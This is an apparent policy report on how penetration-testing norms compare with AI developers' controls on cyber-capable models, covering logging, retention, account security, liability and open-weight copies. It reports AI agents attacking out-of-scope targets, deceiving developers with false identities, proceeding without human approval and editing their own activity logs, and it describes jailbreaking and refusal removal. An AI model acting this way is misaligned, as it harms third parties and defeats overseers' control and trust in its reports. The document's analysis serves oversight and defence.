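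AISI tested Astra on a situation much closer to its own July incident. It simulated a hard security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked internet targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created false identities to deceive the developers. Other models simulated the internet, so no real people were involved. When AISI changed the rules to exclude the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked internet targets in two of 500 runs.

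This is the best evidence available on the effect a clearer document would have had in July. One wording change cut violations about thirtyfold, which suggests that most of the 19 actions were avoidable. A rerun with Mythos 5 would be stronger evidence, because Astra is a different model and the network was simulated. The two remaining violations show that some agents will break an explicit rule. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope every time and still often violated it. Ignorance of the scope was therefore not the main problem, even in the runs with vaguer rules.

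Astra also often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it correctly believed were fake, the results would be weaker evidence about real engagements. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings. An agent's belief that its targets are fake is a poor safeguard either way, since models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before leaving their scope. An operator could tell the agent that every system it can reach is real, but an agent that has seen many tests may not believe it.

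Like Pell when she is unsure, Astra often sought permission. It asked the user in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. This is like Pell ringing the head of security about the payroll password, reaching voicemail and using the password anyway. Larkfield's rules give her a number that somebody answers day and night. Tarn would need to provide the same for its agents, along with software that holds the requested action until a named person approves it. With 30 agents working through the night, that person could have many requests to read.

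## Activity logs

Someone who runs 30 agents overnight will learn most of what they did from the logs the next morning. Penetration testers kept activity logs long before they used agents. AI developers also keep logs, but mainly to catch people misusing their models.

### What a tester writes down

Under the headings that Scarfone and colleagues recommend, Pell's log entry for the break-in on the first night might look like this.

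| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 March, 22:14 |
| Tester | Joan Pell |
| Source | Tarn laptop 1, first listed internet address |
| Target | Booking site |
| Tool and command | The exploit script, with the exact options she typed |
| Comment | Worked; gave administrator's powers; rang head of security at 22:20 |

If an alarm goes off at Larkfield at 22:14, the head of security can compare its time, source and target with this entry and see that Pell caused it, but only if the clocks agree. If the clock on Pell's laptop is ten minutes slow, her entry reads 22:04, the alarm matches nothing in the log, and Larkfield may start an emergency response to its own test.

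Larkfield's programmers also need the exact command so they can reproduce the flaw and, after the repair, check that the command no longer works. If an agent found the flaw, the log should include the commands it ran as well as Pell's prompt, because the same prompt might produce a different attack next time.

The log lists every file Pell uploaded and every account she created, so they can be removed during the clean-up. She might remember a dozen such changes without it, but she couldn't remember what 30 agents did.

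Tarn wrote the log, so if Larkfield blames Pell for a crashed server, the log is a stronger defence when Larkfield's own records agree with it. An agent's account of its own actions deserves even less trust. One of the agents in AISI's July exercise edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so software that the agent can't alter should write the log.

Larkfield's rules require Tarn to delete its test data after the final report, so the two should agree beforehand on who keeps a copy of the log in case of a dispute. The log may be needed for years, since the testers arrested in Iowa settled their case more than six years after the break-in.

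### What the developer stores

An AI developer's logs consist mainly of conversations. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for API users may contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if required by law or needed to protect someone from harm.

Some business customers had arranged for "zero data retention", under which the developer stores no prompts or answers after handling a request. Anthropic restricted this option in June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it now stores conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. This includes Fable, a publicly available version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic also requires retention from everyone enrolled in the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus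 and Sonnet models as well.

Anthropic's reason for keeping activity logs is that some attacks only show up across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Any one version might look like an odd but innocent question. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used login credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

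Anthropic relies mainly on software to read the stored conversations, and by default none of its staff may read them. If the software flags something as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

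### One break-in, three records

Suppose Pell asked a hosted model to write the exploit for the booking site, then ran it herself from her laptop. Larkfield, Tarn and the developer would each see a different part of what happened.

| | Larkfield | Tarn | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the exploit | Nothing | Prompt and answer, if Pell saves them | Prompt, answer, account and time |
| Permission | The signed letter | The signed letter | Tarn's general promise to do only authorised work, and anything Pell says in the prompt |
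| Attack | A strange request to the booking site from one of Tarn's listed addresses | Pell's log entry | Nothing |
| Effect | Somebody using an administrator's powers on the server | What Pell saw on her screen | Nothing, unless she tells the model |

Only Tarn can easily connect the request to the attack. If a thief had done the same thing, the developer would have the prompt and Larkfield would have traces of the break-in, but neither would know about the other's record. An investigator would have to match the two, perhaps by comparing the times and the text of the exploit.

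The client sees even less under the terms for testing firms, because Anthropic does not let clients see the model's raw output. A complete log of an agent's commands could count as raw output, so Tarn might have to edit the log before handing it over, which would make it less useful in a dispute.

The developer sees more when the model is used as an agent. The agent's commands may run on Tarn's laptop, but the model that chooses them runs on the developer's computers, and each command's result is sent there in the next prompt so that the model can choose the next command. The developer's record can then contain the attack and much of its effect in nearly as much detail as Pell's log, though it would still lack the authorisation letter. This makes misuse easier to spot, but the developer also stores far more of Larkfield's secrets.

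### The tester's duty to the client

By the third night, the developer's record could include an unrepaired flaw in the booking site, a map of Larkfield's network and the password to the payroll database. Tarn can wipe its own laptops when the job is over, but not the developer's computers. The report is due two weeks after the last night of testing, so a developer that keeps data for 30 days would hold that night's conversations until 16 days after the report is due. It might keep some of them longer, since its software would probably flag requests for exploits.

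Other businesses have the same problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that for many organisations, retention requirements conflict with security obligations or promises to the people they serve. Customers told Anthropic that trusting another company with their data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents.

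Tarn could ask Larkfield's permission by naming the developer in the data-handling entry of the rules of engagement. If Larkfield refused, Pell would have to work without a hosted model. If Tarn ran a model on its own computers instead, the developer would have no log. Pell could also replace names and addresses with placeholders when she types a prompt. This is harder with an agent, which reads whatever the client's systems send back. Placeholders would also hide the target from the developer, making Pell's requests harder to tell from a thief's.

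Anthropic's limits on human review reduce the chance that an employee reads about Larkfield's flaws. But Tarn may have promised not to give the data to anyone else, and it would then break that promise when the developer stores the conversation, even if nobody opens it.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a temporary exemption that lets eligible customers use Fable without retention for their own internal business. Organisations exempt for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the Cyber Verification Program without retention, again only for internal use. Anthropic counts work for clients as external use. A bank's own red team could therefore use the exemption, but under the December terms Tarn could not rely on it while testing Larkfield, a client to which it owes confidentiality.

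Amazon Bedrock is a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models from several companies. Anthropic offered the programme there only to organisations already exempt from retention, because the programme normally requires that a person be able to review automated flags, which Anthropic says Bedrock does not yet support. Even customers willing to have their conversations stored and reviewed had to go elsewhere or ask for an exemption.

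### Storage under the customer's control

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was in public beta by late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer keeps its conversations in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search them for patterns across requests and write the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

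The beta includes Bedrock, where Amazon runs the safeguards and the data never leaves Amazon's environment. In early December, though, Anthropic still said that wider access to the security programme on Bedrock would come once the new system was available.

In this arrangement, Tarn is the customer because it holds the account. The conversations would stay with a firm that Larkfield already allows to handle its secrets, which removes most of the conflict.

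OpenAI was quicker to promise something similar. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun requiring 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI believed it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without it. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives "a narrowly defined signal indicating the type of activity involved", but its staff do not get the conversation. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and can share them with OpenAI to appeal.

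*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes how the system works. OpenAI began introducing it on 22 September. When a classifier or sampling rule selects an interaction, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. Tarn would therefore still be holding some of Larkfield's data 16 days after the final report, this time in its own storage. Larkfield would have to relax its deletion rule, but at least it has a contract with the firm holding the data.

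Both systems could miss a patient attacker. If OpenAI's stores only interactions selected by a classifier or a sampling rule, it may never record some harmless-looking steps in the long attacks it is meant to find. How much this matters depends on the sampling rate, which Convective doesn't give. Anthropic analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't state its length, and an attacker who waits long enough between steps could keep them from appearing in the same window.

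OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. Customers need approval for zero data retention, and OpenAI does not include it in Daybreak by default. After written notice, OpenAI can also deny it to a customer for particular models. It then either stores that customer's conversations in encrypted form without human review or, to investigate or prevent severe risks, lets staff read those that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

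For most security customers, the two companies differ less than their summer announcements suggested. Both store conversations for about 30 days by default and are giving selected customers a way to hold the data themselves.

### When the customer is the suspect

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, on how Anthropic and OpenAI differed in August. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He added that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

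Alerting the customer makes sense when the customer is honest and somebody has stolen its login, because its security team knows which employees were working at the time and what they were supposed to be doing. Alerts could also help against a dishonest employee. If the incident responders who turned to ransomware had used a model through their employers' accounts, an alert might have reached a colleague who could have stopped them.

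The arrangement works badly when the customer itself is fraudulent. If a group like the one that misused Claude Code got its own account and controlled the storage, the attackers would receive any alert sent to the customer and learn that they had been detected.

OpenAI would still receive the category and severity of the alert and could act on them. But an alert about serious exploit development would fit both Pell's normal work and a thief's. To clear itself, Tarn might have to share conversations about Larkfield's systems with OpenAI, which would require Larkfield's consent. A fraudulent firm could refuse and cite the same duty of confidentiality. A developer that gives up access to the conversations therefore has to rely more on vetting the customer beforehand.

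### What monitoring has found

Developers have published few figures on the misuse they find. Pogorelec cites a September report by Anthropic on an operation against roughly 50 organisations. The 2025 espionage campaign was against about 30. In the newer operation, an agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

These figures are a poor guide to how well the monitoring works, because they count only the targets of operations that Anthropic discovered. There is no count of the operations it missed or of the honest testers its software flagged by mistake. Pogorelec uses the September case to show why a developer should look across requests, but does not say that Anthropic found it through stored conversations.

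The figures show how far an attack can get before anyone stops it. A classifier can block a request before the model answers, but a pattern appears in the logs only after several requests, and by then the attacker may already be inside someone's network.

Stored conversations are still useful at that stage because they can show whom the attacker targeted and which passwords the attacker took. If the only copy was in the attacker's cloud account, the developer could close the account but might not know which victims to warn.

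## Contracts, account control and loss of access

Closing an account is the main penalty a developer can impose on a customer who misuses a model. This is a smaller loss than a penetration tester risks by breaking the rules.

### What a tester stands to lose

Suppose Pell had ignored the head of security, used the password she found and crashed the payroll database the day before payday. Larkfield could sue Tarn for breach of contract to recover the cost of repairing the database and paying its staff by hand. The amount would depend on how the contract divided the risk of damage. The contract might also include an indemnity, in which Tarn promises to cover Larkfield's losses from claims by outsiders. Tarn would then have to pay if Larkfield's employees sued over leaked bank details. Tarn's insurer might refuse to cover something Pell did on purpose, and would probably raise Tarn's premium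 the next year whether or not it paid.

Larkfield could also complain to CREST, and Tarn might then lose its accreditation and the clients who insist on it. Pell could lose her job and face prosecution, because she knew Larkfield had refused. Tarn's other clients might also hear about it, since the firm specialises in clinics, a small market where security staff may well know one another.

Few of these penalties apply to someone who uses a hosted model to break into Larkfield. The developer can act quickly, without going to court. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. But the intruder can apply to another developer, which may not know why the first one cut him off. The first developer could also sue him for signing a false attestation, but contract damages usually cover only the claimant's own loss,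 and most of the loss here is Larkfield's.

Larkfield has no contract with the intruder or the developer. American law lets it sue the intruder for unauthorised access, but it has to find him first. The developer may have his name and payment details, but Larkfield may not know that he used a model.

Honest users can lose access too. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored some organisations' access in June only after the government agreed. Tarn would be wise to promise Larkfield only work that its testers could finish without the model.

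### Liability when an agent exceeds its authorisation

Suppose one of Tarn's agents follows the booking site's connection to the company that texts appointment reminders and breaks into that company's systems, though nobody told it to. The reminder company would want to know whether Tarn or the developer is responsible.

The nearest ruling is Amazon v. Perplexity, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally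 accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

Pell's agent works in much the same way. A model on the developer's computers chooses the commands, and Tarn's laptop sends them. If courts applied the same reasoning to a break-in, they would find that Tarn, not the developer, had accessed the reminder company's system. The result might be different if the agent ran on the developer's servers and contacted the target directly.

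The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ropes & Gray add that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. The reminder company has no contract with Tarn, so it can't bring a contract claim. The court's reasoning would also be little help to OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no outside user.

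Even when it is clear who accessed a system, the statute requires intent, and nobody at Tarn meant to access the reminder company's system. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. It suggests using the statute's recklessness provision against a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it able to reach outside networks. But that provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must still be intentional.

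Cohen and colleagues also cite United States v. Morris, a 1991 decision that upheld Morris's conviction over a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

They advise a company that reduces safeguards to record its risk assessment, how it planned to contain the model and who approved the decision. Such a record, which resembles a penetration tester's paperwork, can help rebut a charge of recklessness. They think the advice is urgent partly because an executive order of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

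Since January 2026, California law has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law covers a firm like Tarn as well as the developer. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, relied on California's hacking statute when it sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face hack. The statute covers causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing it, so it suits a case about agents better than the federal wording does. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group alleges OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness". The group wants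 a court order against such conduct. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order the company to change them and give up any profits they produced. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

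Neither plaintiff owns the systems the agents attacked. Bonta acts for the public, and the law group says responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. An owner may not know it has a claim. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during security tests, and two of the three had not noticed.

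Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* questions whether Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers someone who recklessly or negligently releases a system that causes harm.

In an American civil case, the reminder company might be able to sue both Tarn and the developer, which could then bring claims against each other. One expert in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. Tarn's insurance might not cover its share. The law firm Vorys advises companies to check their cyber and professional liability policies for gaps in coverage when AI causes an incident.

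### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

The head of security would notice if a stranger turned up in Pell's place, but a developer sees only a login, so anyone with the right credential looks like the approved user.

Thieves collect credentials with infostealers, malicious programs that copy login data from infected computers. They especially want session tokens, which keep a user signed in. A copied token often works without a password or a second check. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes one collection, published on Telegram in August 2026, that came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* warns that stolen tokens make abuse harder, though not impossible, to detect.

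Other sellers open accounts themselves. A site called Poison Claude pools accounts that come with free credits, routes its customers' requests through them and charges 5 to 15% of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. It advertised general models, such as Opus 4.8, rather than restricted cyber models, but someone with an approved security account could resell access in the same way. The developer would see one busy account attacking many unrelated targets, as it would with a successful testing firm.

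Outsiders have gained access to at least one restricted model. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reports that the members shared a private Discord channel for tracking unreleased models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group used that person's access, along with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess the model's location. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

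David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the roughly 40 approved companies probably had access. Anthropic later introduced caps on users, but 40 organisations at the Red Team limit of 75 could still have 3,000 approved users in total.

Both companies now require customers to protect their accounts.

| Measure | Where it applies in December 2026 | How it helps |
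|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Anthropic's two upper tiers; Defense Access from 15 December | A fake sign-in page can't capture a login that works on the real one |
| Hardware security keys | Individuals using Daybreak | A thief needs the physical device to sign in |
| Short-lived keys for programs | Anthropic's Defense Access, with a seven-day limit until 15 December | A stolen key soon expires |
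| Approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's developer interface, by default | A copied key fails from elsewhere |
| Single sign-on | Daybreak Red; Specialized Access | An employer can cut off a departing employee in one place |
| Devices the organisation controls | Anthropic's two upper tiers, with malware protection for Specialized Access | Infostealers have a harder time getting in |
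| Background checks | Anthropic's two upper tiers | The employer may learn of a criminal record |

Seven days can be enough time for an agent to carry out an attack. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, and the whole compromise at Hugging Face took about two. This may be why Anthropic will stop allowing these keys in Defense Access from 15 December. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity to get a temporary credential each time, so there is no permanent key for a thief to copy. On its own developer platform, Anthropic already requires the two upper tiers to turn the keys off.

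Strong sign-in can't stop the theft of a session token, because the thief copies the token after the user has signed in. Clean devices and approved addresses help more. None of these measures does much to stop an approved user from lending out a laptop with its security key. Even perfect sign-in would have admitted the contractor in the Mythos case. Checking each request to see whether the account was allowed to use that model would have been a stronger protection there.

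The developer can enforce some of the measures itself. On Anthropic's developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. OpenAI checks a customer's security setup before the customer can use GPT-6 Cyber. But Anthropic relies on customers to attest that they control their devices, much as Larkfield relies on Tarn's word about who has used its laptops.

### Working for clients

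A consultancy sells its skills to others, which is awkward for a developer that wants to know who is using its model. OpenAI's June 2026 terms barred customers from extending their access to third parties. The terms in force in December still forbid resale and "proxying" (passing other people's requests through an approved account).

These terms let customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. This seems to cover Tarn's work for Larkfield, but OpenAI's guide for businesses limits access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". OpenAI directs firms that serve clients to a separate partner programme, the *Daybreak Defense Network*. A partner can build approved capabilities into a product, or offer a managed service in which its own trained staff operate the model and "customers receive the outcome". The listed partners include large security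 companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and OpenAI doesn't promise to accept applicants.

Anthropic divides client work into three types, with separate approval for each service or product.

| Type | Who directs the model | What the client gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | The product, within limits its maker sets | Results, but no raw output from the model | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
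| Unconstrained product | Often the client, who may write prompts | Possibly the model's own answers | Closed |

When Anthropic introduced its new tiers in October, it accepted applications only for managed services. It has since opened constrained products for defensive work, but still allows only the firms it approved to do the more dangerous work.

The managed service is the closest match to a penetration test. Larkfield hires Tarn, Pell uses the model, and Larkfield gets a report without using the model itself. Tarn has to tell Anthropic how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without approval. It tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so Larkfield doesn't need its own account and has no login that could be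 stolen.

This arrangement also restores some of the penalties that a lone user escapes. If Pell misuses the model at Larkfield, Larkfield can sue Tarn, and Anthropic can end Tarn's access. But Anthropic approves the service rather than each job, so it may never learn about Larkfield or see what the authorisation letter excludes. The reminder company is still not a party to either contract.

The seller of a constrained product must also check that each customer controls the site it scans. Suppose a company sells a scanner that uses the model to check whether reported flaws are real. A thief could subscribe, enter Larkfield's web address and learn which flaws to attack, all without writing a prompt. To prevent this, the seller could require each customer to add a code to the domain's public records before scanning.

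The main drawback of a managed service is that it reaches fewer clients. If each of 75 approved testers completed two jobs a month, the firm could serve 1,800 clients a year. An automatic product might check that many booking sites in one night and start again the next evening. Larkfield, by comparison, pays Tarn for ten nights in March. Agents would let each tester take on more jobs, but staff would still have to review everything a client receives.

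This is likely to affect small organisations most. A clinic that can't afford Tarn can use a generally available model to review its code, but that model will probably refuse to break into its booking site to show that a flaw is real.

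## What happens when the model itself can be copied

If a hosted model won't help a clinic break into its own booking site, the clinic can download an open-weight model and try that instead. A thief can do the same. Neither needs an account, so no developer checks who they are or stores what they ask.

Penetration-testing norms govern what a known person does to a known system, and they apply no matter who else has the tools. When the head of security tells Pell to stop, she keeps every program on her laptop and loses only her permission to use them on Larkfield. A developer can instead close Pell's account, which takes the model away from her but doesn't change what Larkfield permits. That penalty works only if she can't get a similar model elsewhere.

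### Cobalt Strike and the FireEye theft

Security companies have tried before to keep testing tools away from criminals. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, screens buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals got copies anyway, broke the licence checks and shared the cracked versions, which ransomware gangs used widely.

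In March 2023 a federal court in New York let Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group act against servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's penetration-testing tool. Microsoft said ransomware families associated with those copies were behind more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and Europol said 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

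Screening buyers of Cobalt Strike failed because a single leaked copy could supply everyone else. Going after servers worked better, at least against the copies investigators could see. An attacker using Cobalt Strike controls infected machines from a server on the internet, and investigators can scan for servers that behave that way. A copied model doesn't need such a server, because its holder can run it on a private machine that accepts no outside connections. The police can still look for the servers an attacker uses to reach victims, but if they seize those, the attacker will still have the model.

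In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its testers used on clients. It published more than 300 rules for detecting the tools and a list of 16 known flaws for defenders to patch first. None of the tools relied on an undisclosed flaw, and FireEye said at the time that it had seen no sign of anyone using them.

FireEye could write detection rules for its stolen tools because it knew exactly which files the thieves had. A model writes new code for each target, so no set of rules could cover everything a stolen model might produce. FireEye's list of software flaws would be easier to imitate. A developer whose weights were stolen could run the same model on popular software and tell the makers which flaws to fix first.

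### Release, theft and imitation

Most copies of capable models exist because a developer published the weights. Restricting publication to trusted people has a poor record because, as with Cobalt Strike, a single approved holder can leak what they were given. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

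A thief could also copy weights that the developer meant to keep private. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April used it on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. If they had taken the weights, they would have had the model permanently, from nearly the same day as its first approved users.

A third way is distillation, or training one model on another model's answers. The imitator doesn't need access to the original weights and usually gets a weaker model, but it can save a lot of research. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The article adds that Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests lend some support to the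 charge. The link may be that Fable refuses much exploit work, which would leave an imitator few such answers to learn from. But a company that hadn't focused on hacking would get the same results, so this is weak evidence.

Access tiers help against distillation because someone imitating the model needs a large number of its answers and has to get them through accounts. Caps on users, monitoring, and Anthropic's rule that a testing firm's clients may not see the model's raw output make those answers harder to collect, though stolen and resold accounts make it easier. Closing the accounts doesn't recover answers that have already been collected.

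### What a copied model no longer has

A copy of the model's weights does not include the developer's classifiers. The copied model will still refuse some requests at first, but a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can remove most refusals without removing the model's ability to do the tasks it refused.

Further training can greatly reduce a model's refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, completed nearly all of the attack requests that Sol mostly refused. OpenAI has far more resources than most people who download a model, but reducing refusals doesn't require them. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two tests, for less than $200. That model is now very old, and newer ones may be easier or harder to retrain in this way.

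Often nobody needs to remove a copied model's safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, the model refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

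The controls that developers borrowed from penetration testing fare very differently once a copy exists.

| Control | With a copied model |
|---|---|
| Identity checks by the developer | Fail, because the holder never applies |
| Developer's stored conversations | Fail, because prompts never reach the developer |
| Closing the account | Fails, because there is no account |
| Caps on users and bans on resale | Fail, because anyone can make another copy |
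| Tester's own log | Survives for an honest tester, whose client requires it |
| Contract between client and tester | Survives, whatever tools the tester uses |
| Owner's consent | Survives, because the owner decides about the system, whoever made the tool |
| Criminal law | Survives, because it punishes the person who breaks in |

The controls that still apply after a model is copied are the ones penetration testing relied on before AI models existed. If Pell used a copied model to open the payroll database, she would break the same law and contract as if she had typed the password herself.

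Penetration-testing norms still apply when a model is copied, but they don't stop a thief from using it. The law works only if somebody identifies him, and no developer has a record of the copied model's use to match against the break-in. Investigators have only the traces he left on Larkfield's network and on servers along the way.

### How far open models are behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open-weight model with the closed model of similar hacking ability and counts the months between their releases. The gap was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

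The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in subjects such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer networks than tasks.

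The open models also cost less. A long run on one of the networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but that may not matter to someone who can run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Closed models sometimes improve in jumps, so an open model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. In the original ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Mythos Preview solved 157, according to results quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The open models in AISI's comparison had caught up with closed models from before that jump, and AISI warns that the comparison doesn't predict how soon open models will match the newer ones.

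The joint test in July suggested that Kimi K3 had not yet matched the best US models. Each model was given 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With their safeguards off, the best US models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious result, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did so on none. Overall, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network in one of ten attempts, and many real businesses are more like that network than like Chrome.

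More recent comparisons cover general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and that of the first public closed model with the same score on an index of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

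Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because developers can train models to do well on public tests.

None of these general figures measures hacking. Raschka's figure also counts from a closed model's public release, but members of Project Glasswing and Fairwind got some models before release, so their actual head start could be longer than 93 days.

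### What attackers are using

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine agent programs written for red teams with what the NCSC calls "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex is the agent program getting the most attention. API resellers sell access to a hosted model through other people's accounts.

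As with Cobalt Strike, criminals are using a tool made for testers, but this one includes a model to operate it. Attackers also reportedly buy illicit access to hosted models from resellers, which they wouldn't need to do if open models did everything they wanted. Some may simply prefer not to run their own hardware, but the trade suggests that hosted models still offer attackers something extra, and that controlling access to them therefore still has some effect.

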